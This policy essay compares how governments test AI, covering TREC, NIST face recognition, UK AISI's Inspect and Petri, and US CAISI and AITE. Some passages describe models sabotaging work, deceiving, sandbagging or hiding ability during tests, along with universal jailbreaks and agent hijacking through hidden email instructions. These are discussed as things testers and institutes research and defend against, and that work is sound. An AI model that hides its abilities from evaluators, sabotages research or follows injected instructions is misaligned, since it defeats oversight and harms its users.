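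The study instead used contingent valuation, a method that environmental economists use to value clean air. It asks people directly what something without a market price is worth to them. An online survey asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least $Y to their organisation's research, where

Y = (M + N × R × V × P) × X.

M is the fee for joining a consortium that distributes language data, roughly $200,000 for a company. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, R is the share of them the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. The question was first asked with P at 50%, then repeated with a higher P if the respondent said yes or a lower P if the respondent said no.

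If a company had used TREC for ten years and had ten researchers, all known to the respondent, the survey would first ask whether TREC had been worth at least $9.3 million to it. The figure would rise to $12.2 million after a yes and fall to $5.7 million after a no. The lowest figure on the scale was $2 million, and only respondents who rejected it could enter a smaller number. People's answers tend to drift towards the first number they see, a weakness that Rowe and colleagues acknowledge.

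The estimate uses only the answers of the 93 respondents, out of 404, who worked for American organisations. They put the benefits at $105 million, or $153 million once the study extended their answers to organisations that had not replied. TREC cost its funders about $29 million between 1991 and 2009. After discounting at 7% a year, each dollar spent brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits.

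These figures are probably too high, or at least unreliable. The study recruited respondents through TREC's own mailing list, among other channels, and acknowledges that people who had benefited were more likely to reply. On the other hand, it left out all the benefits to people who use search engines. Even if the benefits were only a third of the lower estimate, they would still cover TREC's cost.

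Survey respondents estimated that web search engines met people's needs 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and attributed 32% of the improvement to TREC. This is the survey's most striking result but also its weakest, and Rowe and colleagues urged caution about it and left it out of their totals. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, praised TREC for reviving search research, but told them that it had mattered less to web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies, so his caveat applies to most of the decade the estimate covers.

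Varian's remark also helps explain TREC's influence. Researchers came for documents and relevance judgements they could not get elsewhere, but NIST had less to offer a company that had copied much of the web. Without TREC, the search companies would presumably still have built large private collections once the web grew. It would have been harder for universities, and for a start-up like Inktomi that relied on published research.

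### Face recognition

In NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit their software and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. NIST now tests AI models the same way in AITE.

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how similar any two lists are, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so neither error rate means much without the other.

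Face recognition accuracy rose quickly in these tests. In 2002 the best software failed to confirm a person's identity 20% of the time, and about five years later the figure was 1%, according to Live Science's *Feds*. Searching a large database for a matching face is harder. ExecutiveBiz gives the failure rates in NIST's search tests as 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The 2018 round covered 127 algorithms from 39 developers. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports that the main dataset had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people.

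Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks* reports that NIST credited convolutional neural networks for the twentyfold improvement after 2014. These networks had already worked well on ImageNet, which academics built, so NIST's test did not produce the method. The test may still have helped the method spread, because if a vendor stuck with older techniques, both the vendor and its customers could see rivals pass it in a public ranking. By 2018, 28 developers had beaten the best result of late 2013. Without the test, face recognition would very likely still have improved, but buyers would have found it harder to tell which vendors had kept up.

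In 2019 NIST used the same set-up to compare error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth, differences that vendors had competed over much less (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). It ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with race data, so for the other sets NIST used country of birth and limited the comparison to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

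False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. If a border agency set its threshold so that the software wrongly matched one pair of Eastern Europeans in 100,000, a hundredfold difference would mean that it wrongly matched one pair of West Africans in 1,000. Rates were also higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. False negative rates varied less, usually by less than a factor of three.

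The results varied considerably between algorithms. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter, though the study did not test this. Some developers supplied very accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. At least some vendors had therefore largely solved a problem that their competitors still had, and NIST supplied more than 1,200 pages of charts showing each vendor how its algorithms compared.

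It is hard to show that vendors then changed their products, because the 2019 study tested their software at only one point in time. Showing an effect would require testing successive versions of each vendor's software to see whether the gap between groups narrowed faster than overall errors fell, since more accurate algorithms tend to have smaller gaps anyway. The industry's public response was about how to interpret the results. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, published a paper citing a think-tank report, "The Critics Were Wrong", which argued that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. A vendor that cares enough to argue about a test may also care enough to fix its software, but the industry's response doesn't show that any vendor did.

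The study could also have reduced errors without any vendor changing anything, because an airport could use the charts to choose an algorithm with no detectable gap. Grother and colleagues wrote partly for such buyers, and advised them to test the software on their own images as well. NIST still runs the programme, and in 2023 split it into one series for recognising people and another for other face analysis, such as estimating age.

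### Money, data, buyers and rank today

DARPA's funding gave it influence over speech researchers that no government has over the largest AI developers. Church wrote in 2017 that industry investment had far outgrown government grants. TREC cost its funders about $29 million over 19 years, a sum that would hardly change the plans of a company training frontier models. It might change the plans of universities and small firms, which write many of the benchmarks that the big companies use.

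Scarce data is a more promising source of influence. The large developers have more ordinary text and code than any government could give them, so a general test built on public material would probably lose influence, as TREC's web collections did. But governments hold material that companies cannot easily obtain, such as border photographs, details of real cyberattacks and classified knowledge about weapons. A developer has to go to the government to learn how its model performs on such material, but it will only want to know if the answer affects its sales, its legal position or its own view of what is safe to release.

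General-purpose models have millions of users outside government, so governments are also less important as buyers than they were in face recognition, where police forces and border agencies are obvious customers. A procurement test could still matter to a developer that wants defence or public-sector contracts, and it might influence private buyers who cannot test models themselves.

Of the incentives these earlier tests created, ranking probably carries over best to today's AI developers, who clearly like to come first. But they have many rankings to choose from, as Baack and colleagues' count of benchmarks showed. A face recognition vendor that did badly in NIST's test could not easily point to another test that used millions of official photographs.

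The older tests also had the advantage that everyone involved wanted roughly the same thing. DARPA wanted fewer transcription errors, and so did any company that hoped to sell dictation software. Better search results and more accurate face matching had obvious customers too, so the tests mostly encouraged improvements that the market already rewarded. Governments now also want to measure qualities that customers may not pay for, such as whether a model refuses to help a user attack someone else. The nearest precedent is the 2019 demographic study, which is also the test with the least evidence that it changed products.

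## United Kingdom: widely used software without legal power

AI developers do not have to use British software or show the British government a model before release. The UK's AISI offers free tools that are used well beyond government, and its staff test new models by agreement with the companies. Britain is therefore a good test of the sceptics' claim that tooling changes little without rewards or penalties.

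### Inside Inspect

A test in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. An early edition of the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation sets up a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Each row of the dataset contains a short story, a question about it and the correct answer. In one row, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah then moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the question is where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is the pantry, but it would be the bucket if the question were about Noah, who left before she moved the sweater.

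The solver determines how the model arrives at its answer. In this example, it tells the model to reason step by step, calls the model, and then has it criticise its answer and try to improve it. If a user keeps only the call to the model, the evaluation scores the model's first attempt. Both runs would produce a "theory of mind" score on the same questions, but the scores could differ considerably.

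A solver can also be a complete agent. In the current version of the software, users can give the task to Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, according to the newer edition of the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide. The score then measures the coding product as well as the model inside it.

A model's score can depend on formatting as well as correctness. In the guide's mathematics example, the model has to finish with a line that begins "ANSWER:". The scorer takes what follows and uses a model to check whether it is equivalent to the correct expression, since 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x are the same answer written differently. If the line is missing, the scorer marks the answer wrong, even if the model solved the problem earlier in its response. A model that solves 80 out of 100 problems but omits the line in ten of those 80 scores 70%.

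When a task involves tools, the model runs wherever its provider hosts it, and only the commands it issues run in the sandbox. A container on a laptop is enough for simple tasks. Inspect also supports Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines.

Evaluators can cap the number of messages, the amount of text, the time or the cost. The choice matters when models differ in price, because a cap of $5 per challenge allows a cheap model many more steps than an expensive one, while a cap of 30 messages sets the same limit for both.

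Inspect saves a log of each run to a folder on the user's machine. Users can read the transcript of every attempt in a viewer or convert the logs into tables for statistical work. Others have started to build on the format. For example, the research organisation Transluce wrote functions that import Inspect logs into its own software, Docent, according to its *Inspect* page. If more tools do this, AISI's choices about what a log contains will determine what the usual record of an AI evaluation includes, which could matter more than any single test AISI writes. However, outsiders can use a log only if the person who ran the test agrees to share it.

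### The Playbook and its users

Inspect lacks most of what a serious tester needs. On 18 June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which has five layers, to cover what is missing.

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect itself, for repeatable tests that work with different providers' models and with agents |
| Isolate | Safe places to run untrusted code, with stricter containment for riskier work |
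| Connect | A link between researchers and model providers that lets the organisation audit calls and control costs |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power, and a route to a working application |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale capacity for the largest open-weight models |

Researchers can use one component without the others. The UK AI Security Institute also suggests that organisations use the whole design for "building their own AISI". The components at the top of the table are easier to copy than those at the bottom. Anyone can copy Inspect for free, but a small country that follows the advice on Scale still needs a supercomputer.

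According to AISI's announcement of the Playbook, Inspect has more than 240 contributors and Inspect Evals has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The second number probably refers to tasks, because Inspect Evals' account of its May 2026 changes lists more than 120 evaluations and more than 200 tasks, and one evaluation can contain several tasks. The numbers of contributors and evaluations don't measure how much the software is used, since a contributor may have fixed one line of code and some evaluations may be unused.

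The named users are better evidence. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own framework. It said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build, particularly secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). It now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, which measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, has built a cloud platform on Inspect and contributes code to Inspect itself. One of its engineers called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

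Apollo moved its own work to Inspect for engineering reasons, because it was better software, and AISI's announcement gives no sign that Apollo began to measure different things as a result. METR added code to Inspect so that it could run larger and more complex evaluations, so METR has arguably influenced Inspect more than Inspect has influenced METR's choice of tests. Both organisations specialise in testing models that other companies build, so their adoption of Inspect is strong evidence that the software is good but only indirect evidence about its effect on developers.

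Inspect also gives AISI little leverage over the organisations that use it. Under the licence, METR could copy the software and develop it independently if AISI took it in a direction METR didn't want. Nor does AISI develop Inspect alone. The current guide credits both AISI and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect.

### From a collection to a register

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of worked examples. Anyone could submit code for a new test, which joined a single shared package once it passed a lengthy review. This arrangement caused two problems as the collection grew.

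The technical problem was that two tests might need different versions of the same software, which a user cannot easily install in one package. If the maintainers did not specify exact versions, a software update could change a test's results even though the test itself had not changed. The other problem was the review, which kept quality up but took so much work that it held back submissions. The maintainers borrowed their solution from other software projects that had outgrown a central store, such as a popular collection of set-up files for Kubernetes.

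All new tests have gone into the register since 8 May 2026. Authors keep their own code, and each entry points to one exact version of it, which users install separately from all other tests. If an author later makes the questions easier, the entry still points to the old version until someone submits an update.

According to the Inspect Evals user guide, automatic checks first confirm that a submission has the right format, that its code is public, that the version exists and that the name is free. For new entries and significant changes, Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code to check that the test exists and would run, that the description is accurate, and that the code does nothing malicious, such as mining cryptocurrency or stealing passwords. Maintainers can overrule Claude's objections but not the automatic checks, and authors can appeal if they think Claude has made a mistake.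 An American developer's model therefore helps screen submissions to a British government register of tests, some of which people will run on Claude. This is an odd arrangement, though the checks are too mechanical to give Anthropic much influence.

The register is in the British government's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Its two guides mention maintainers but don't name them. Authors maintain their own tests. Another organisation, Generality Labs, maintains an optional template that helps authors write tests to a good standard.

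AISI gave up a good deal of control over content in this change. Under the old system, a test had to meet guidelines on matters such as validity and scoring to join the collection. The guidelines are now advisory, and the maintainers plan to display how well each test follows them. A company could now list a test on which its own model scores well, as long as the test runs and the company describes it honestly.

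AISI still hosts the older tests and sets the entry rules, which it could tighten. It also decides what information users see about a test's quality, and every test in the register has to run on Inspect. This gives AISI influence over how people write tests, but very little over what they test.

### Petri and the direction of influence

Government also adopts methods from companies. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software for testing AI models for worrying behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. One AI model, the auditor, simulates a situation and converses with the model under test. Another, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them. In a test for sabotage, for example, the auditor might ask for help with a safety experiment, and the judge would look for signs that the tested model secretly spoiled the work.

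Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company also reports that AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) also mentions AISI's use of the tool. That update added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to stop models from noticing they are being tested.

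This was a sensible choice for AISI, which saved months of work and got a tool already tried on real models. But Anthropic made the initial decisions about what counts as deception or excessive flattery and how severely to score it. Anthropic has also had the chance to correct whatever Petri found in each new Claude model, which might give Claude an advantage if AISI compared several companies' models using Petri's standard scenarios. There is no evidence that this has distorted any AISI result, and AISI can largely avoid the problem by writing its own scenarios.

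Anthropic evidently saw the difficulty and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people would regard the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* on 8 May, the day Inspect Evals became a register. The new version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adjust each one. An addition called Dish makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in actual use.

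The transfer makes it harder for Anthropic to bias Petri in future, but the scenarios and scoring that Meridian Labs inherited are still largely Anthropic's work. Mitchell also points out that open tools don't settle what behaviour is acceptable. Meridian Labs now develops Petri, which began at Anthropic, and helps to develop Inspect, which began in government. If Inspect is an example of the state shaping how industry tests its models, Petri is an example of the reverse.

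### Whose tests lead to changes

A system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model, is a better place than a press release to look for government influence. But a mention of AISI in one may mean that AISI wrote the test, that it ran a test somebody else wrote, or that it only supplied Inspect, the software the developer used to run its own test.

Tests made by AI companies are easy to find in Inspect. The guide's opening example uses SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The tutorial's hacking exercise is a shortened version of a test in Inspect Evals whose name starts with "gdm", for Google DeepMind. A developer that reported a score on either test could truthfully say it had used the British government's evaluation software, even though the government had no part in choosing the questions. Anthropic's alignment assessments call for the same caution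 because they use Petri, which is the company's own test even though a nonprofit now maintains it.

AISI does write tests that companies have less commercial reason to write. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself to other computers, and methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability during a test. Beaumont is AISI's director, so this is the institute's own account. In June 2026 AISI added RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks, in text and speech and in five languages. If developers began to report RealityTest scores for new models, that would be much better evidence that AISI steers AI development than another hundred benchmarks in the register.

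The best evidence that AISI's work has changed AI products comes from attacks on safeguards, the measures developers use to stop people from extracting harmful information or help. In 2025 AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack their protections against biological misuse from end to end. They found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests. Beaumont says the work with developers led to "concrete mitigations", and both companies also reported that government testers had helped them strengthen their safeguards.

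Government tests can be traced to repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is less clear how far those repairs went. A company can respond to a jailbreak by training the model differently or by adding a filter that blocks the prompts, and a filter may leave the model just as likely to help anyone who gets around it. If AISI reports 40 successful prompts and the company blocks those 40, a repeat of the test will show a perfect result, but a slightly different prompt may still work. If a system card gave the success rate of new attacks before and after the repair, it would show how far the repair went for that model.

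Beaumont describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that began in late 2025, with shared data and joint papers on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. The partnership may affect future models, but Beaumont reports no specific fix resulting from it. The review also reports that AISI and the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, and that AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but neither figure shows how many models developers changed as a result.

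These results depended little on Inspect's popularity. Companies acted on the jailbreaks because AISI's staff had access to the safeguards and the skill to break them, and because a universal jailbreak embarrasses any company that has promised to prevent one. An institute with the same experts and no public software could probably have achieved most of these results. Free software may still have helped indirectly by attracting good engineers to AISI and giving it a reputation that made companies willing to cooperate.

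### What the law allows

AISI has no statutory powers over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in November 2026 that AISI is not a regulator and that its work has relied on voluntary cooperation. The committee warned that under this arrangement a company may keep an unreleased model from AISI or stay silent about an incident, and that nothing has to happen when the two disagree about a model's safety. A developer can release a model even if AISI thinks a safeguard is too weak.

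Britain relies on agreements with AI developers rather than legal powers. By the end of 2025 the government had signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, each of which included a commitment to work with AISI. These agreements depend on goodwill, and a company that stopped finding AISI's tests useful would have little reason to keep cooperating.

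Ministers have long preferred to leave AISI without statutory powers. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government would grant them. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). For example, a medical regulator would watch how hospitals use a model, but nobody would regulate the model itself. In April 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a similar answer to a question about compulsory safety assessments. He described AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

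On 19 October the government moved some way towards compulsion by proposing an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives a much more alarming account, in which the government would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The law could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model.

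Smith opposes the clause, so she has reason to emphasise its reach, and the government has reason to play it down. Either way, ministers planned further legislation and an industry consultation before the details were settled. A month after ministers proposed the amendment, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the ten gaps in the British system.

The UK looks unlikely to pass a general AI law soon. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The argument has some force, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and could release their models in Britain late or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that,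 compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

These figures suggest less harm than Reynolds fears. Companies held back 7% of releases in Britain even though it has no general AI law, so other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial priorities, must account for much of the delay. The difference between Britain and the EU, which has such a law, is four percentage points. The AI Act may not explain all of that difference, and a British law could be more or less strict than the European one. Still, the comparison does not support the claim that a law requiring access for testers would cut Britain off from new releases.

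*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Legal powers would secure its access to models, but they could also make engineers at AI companies more guarded with the people who test their models. The dozens of vulnerabilities came out of joint work, which is difficult to compel. The committee proposes protecting voluntary cooperation and adding legal duties to it. That seems right for the case that worries the committee most, in which a developer has a dangerous model and does not want AISI to see it.

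### The international network

AISI also tries to influence testing through other governments. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. After a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the group replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the UK became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced.

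The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the members' early agreements, which are fairly basic. Evaluators should first decide what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report uncertainty, check transcripts for errors, and write headline findings that a policymaker can follow. They should also test in different languages and cultural settings, because a safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere.

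The members could not agree on how much freedom to allow in a standard template for reports. They also left open how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and instructions, rather than the model alone. Nor did they settle whether testers should always begin with a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Some do, but others pointed out that many tests, including most public benchmarks, aren't designed to measure risk.

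In July 2026 the network, known as NAAIMES, completed its first joint guidance, the much more detailed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says that evaluators should score every model's answers by the same criteria, but may give models different prompts if the aim is to measure the best each can do, because a prompt that confuses one model would make it look less capable than it is. Evaluators should also check that they are testing the intended model. Companies that host a model sometimes compress it to save computing power, which can lower its scores, so the guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's published ones and investigating any large gap.

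The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, mostly automatically scored tests of capability. It does not cover writing new tests, interpreting results, attacking safeguards, testing how a model is inclined to behave, or studying how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It refers readers elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing agents. This excludes the jailbreak work, the sabotage tests and most of what makes AISI useful to developers. The parts of testing that threaten nobody were the easiest for ten governments with different interests to agree on.

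They have made some progress on the harder parts. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise on evaluating agents, led by the UK, Singapore and Japan, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Individual members have also published on the open questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding material that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The network plans to cover agents in its next guidance.

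The guidance helps AISI because it names two testing frameworks, AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and a new testing institute in Kenya or Australia that follows it will probably start with one of them. Britain coordinated the guidance, but its methods owe at least as much to the United States. It builds chiefly on a NIST draft on benchmark testing and refers readers to that draft throughout.

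## United States: public tests beside a classified benchmark

NIST wrote the draft that the international guidance is mainly based on, but much American testing is closed to the public. NIST runs AITE, which combines secret test data with a public leaderboard. CAISI, which is also part of NIST, tests models for national security risks and publishes only some of its findings. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models cross the benchmark's threshold.

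### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration kept it but removed "safety" from its name. It renamed the centre again in autumn 2026, around the time the president ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The centre's purpose has also changed. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST also expects the centre to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

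Under the first agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some leading developers.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It can test their models in classified settings and study versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Testing those versions reveals capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The Business Software Alliance, the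 software industry's trade body, called CAISI the right home for this work.

According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), such agreements let CAISI's staff use a model before and after release, and the developer waives its terms of service so that staff can try to jailbreak it. In return, the developer receives the results in confidence and can use them to improve its safeguards. CAISI also has research agreements with groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio that give it access to private benchmarks, so it relies partly on tests that others wrote, as AISI does with Petri.

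CAISI also draws on expertise from elsewhere in government for dangerous subjects. It chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the taskforce has not disclosed its benchmarks.

CAISI has been more open about its work on hijacking. A hijacked AI agent might, for example, follow instructions hidden in an email and forward its user's files to a stranger. To test for this, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built an automated attacker, which tries many malicious instructions, keeps the most promising, alters them and tries again.

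CAISI measures how much effort it takes to break each model, because NIST says that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. For example, two models might both withstand a fixed list of 50 attacks, but one might break after 20 more attempts and the other only after 2,000. CAISI has released evaluation code from its hijacking work, so developers can run similar tests themselves.

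CAISI took comments on its draft guidance on automated benchmarks until 31 March 2026. It also planned guidelines on securing agents and on preventing distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from someone else's. Developers are free to ignore the benchmark draft, and its effect on them is unclear.

### Buying as a source of leverage

CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models. The agency could use these evaluations to exclude models by setting a minimum score on, for example, the hijacking test, but there is no public sign that it has set one.

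The White House considered a stronger measure. In May 2026 its cyber office was working on a framework that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A developer that failed the tests could have lost all its public-sector customers at once.

Trump left this requirement out of the executive order he signed four weeks later. He did tell officials to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service, a separate presidential memorandum of 5 June requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Somebody will have to measure those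 qualities, and whoever writes the test will gain some influence over companies that want defence contracts.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". This was the most prominent use of the government's buying power in 2026, and it had nothing to do with a test. Other developers could learn that they may lose government business in a dispute over contract terms, however well their models score.

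### AITE: three tasks and an example model

NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE. Data providers supply the secret datasets and learn how well leading models do their kind of work, without having to build a test themselves. Model providers learn how their models compare with others. NIST handles the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not secret enough to classify.

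In the early phases, NIST selects data providers by how easily it can add their test and how much impact it expects the test to have. It takes models in order of arrival, as capacity allows. The *AITE Overview* says that NIST posts results for all submitted systems, along with the organisations that submitted them. A company therefore cannot hide a bad score after entering, but it can stay out if it expects one. As a result, the leaderboard may mainly show companies that expected to do well.

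AITE began with three tasks. In each, the model receives text and an image and answers in text.

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

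The genome test is large enough to distinguish models with fairly similar error rates. If a model gets 10% of the test's 10,000 items wrong, and the items are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points.

For the public safety task, NIST's choice of measure also affects what developers would optimise. In its usual form, a detection cost function is

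cost = C_miss × P_miss × P_event + C_false × P_false × (1 − P_event),

where P_miss is the share of real events that the model misses, P_false is the share of uneventful images on which it raises an alarm, and P_event is how often events occur. The test's owner sets the two costs, C_miss and C_false.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one image in 100 shows an emergency. Model A misses 10% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. Model B misses 30% and raises a false alarm on 1%. If both errors carry a penalty of 1, Model B ranks first, with an average penalty of 0.013 per image against 0.051 for Model A. If the penalty for a missed emergency is 100, Model A ranks first, with 0.15 against 0.31. NIST could therefore reverse the ranking by changing this one penalty, which would give developers a reason to build a different product.

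NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (24 July 2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model. The overview's table of models still has only one entry, an open-source model from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1". NIST needs developers to take part before any company could be embarrassed by its place in the ranking.

NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. It will first add a few tests and models while it practises working with outsiders, then cover a wider range of subjects, then add tests and models in large numbers, and finally keep growing as needs change. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and to run everything automatically. The road map has no dates because progress depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

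AITE gives developers less reason to take part than TREC, NIST's text search contest, did. Researchers joined TREC partly for documents they could take away and work on, whereas AITE's participants never see the data and get only a score. NIST's face recognition tests had the same drawback, but vendors entered because border agencies and police forces read the results. AITE may attract developers who want to sell to its data providers. A fire service that supplies images, for example, might well buy the model that does best on them. But a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has little reason to enter a test about quantum dots.

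### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. NIST has only a consulting role, although it houses the government's main AI testing centre.

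The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

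Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press reports often count them from the public release. For example, a company might give a model to officials on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March, and to the public in May. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

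Trump also stated that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for AI models. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created one through the order, because it cites no existing statute that would allow this and Congress has not passed a new one.

The classified benchmark gives developers a different incentive from a leaderboard, because a high score may bring a month's delay and a government say in who gets the model first, rather than prestige. To avoid this, a developer could train its model to be worse at hacking, which might suit the government, or to hide its ability during the test, which would not.

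Secrecy makes it harder to aim just below the threshold, but a company that submits several models can estimate where it is. If the NSA designates a model that solves 70% of the company's own hacking challenges but not one that solves 55%, the company knows the threshold is roughly between those two levels.

The section covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall below the threshold, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, major developers could also decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

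Staffing is also a question. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's workforce by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

### What CAISI still publishes

Within about a week of the order, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside government. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

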